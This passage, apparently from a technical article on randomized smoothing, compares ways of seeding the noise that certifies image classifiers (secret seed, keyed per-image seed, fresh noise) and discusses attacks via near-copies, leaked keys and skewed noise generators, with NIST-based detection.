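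Another approach is to compute the seed for each picture from the picture itself and a secret key. Like storing answers, this stops an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting the same picture, but not by submitting near-copies, because changing a single bit produces a new seed and practically independent noise. A small colour picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker can make 3,072 near-copies by changing the lowest bit of one value at a time. In the example where a vote of 100 noisy copies is wrong 0.78% of the time, about 24 of these near-copies would get the wrong label.

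As long as the key is secret, the attacker can't predict the noise for each distinct picture, so the previous section's proof for fresh noise applies to distinct pictures. If the key leaks, the attacker can search offline, with a new draw of noise for each candidate. This can be worse than leaking a single fixed seed. For a linear f, an attacker with the fixed seed learns only one shifted boundary, while an attacker with the key gets an independent chance with each candidate.

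Drawing fresh noise for every query avoids the need for these secrets. ProxC relies on fresh noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that this requires no permanently secret seed. The operator can even publish the noise after each answer, as long as nobody can use it to predict later noise.

| Source of the noise | Same picture again | Picture with one bit changed | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
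| One secret seed | Same answer | Same noise, usually the same answer | Offline search against one set of noise |
| Seed from picture and key | Same answer | New noise | Offline search with new noise for each candidate |
| Fresh noise | New noise | New noise | Past noise doesn't help |

Votes that use fresh noise can still be easy to audit. The operator can draw a new unpredictable seed for each query after the picture arrives and record it with the answer, so that an auditor can reproduce the vote exactly. The remaining disadvantage is that an attacker can resend the same picture. The operator can handle this with larger votes or by accumulating votes, as described in the previous section.

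### Compromised generators

All of these arrangements require noise that is actually Gaussian. One version of the attack by Dahiya and colleagues described earlier skewed the noise to one side. It overstated the certified radius by up to 81 times, and more than doubled it for 18% of the images in the comparison.

How well standard tests detect the tampering depends on how much output they examine. With streams of a million bits, three of the tests recommended by NIST, the American standards agency, detected every version, including the one that produced the 81-fold figure. The two subtlest versions became detectable only in streams longer than about 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. These two versions inflated the radius by factors of up to 18 and 6. One of them also passed a test that directly checked 5,000 noise values for a Gaussian shape.

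Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian noise itself, with several tests and around 100,000 samples. They consider continuous testing of a running system impractical because NIST's test suite takes hours. With fixed noise, the operator can instead test the whole set once before deployment and then check that nobody has changed it.
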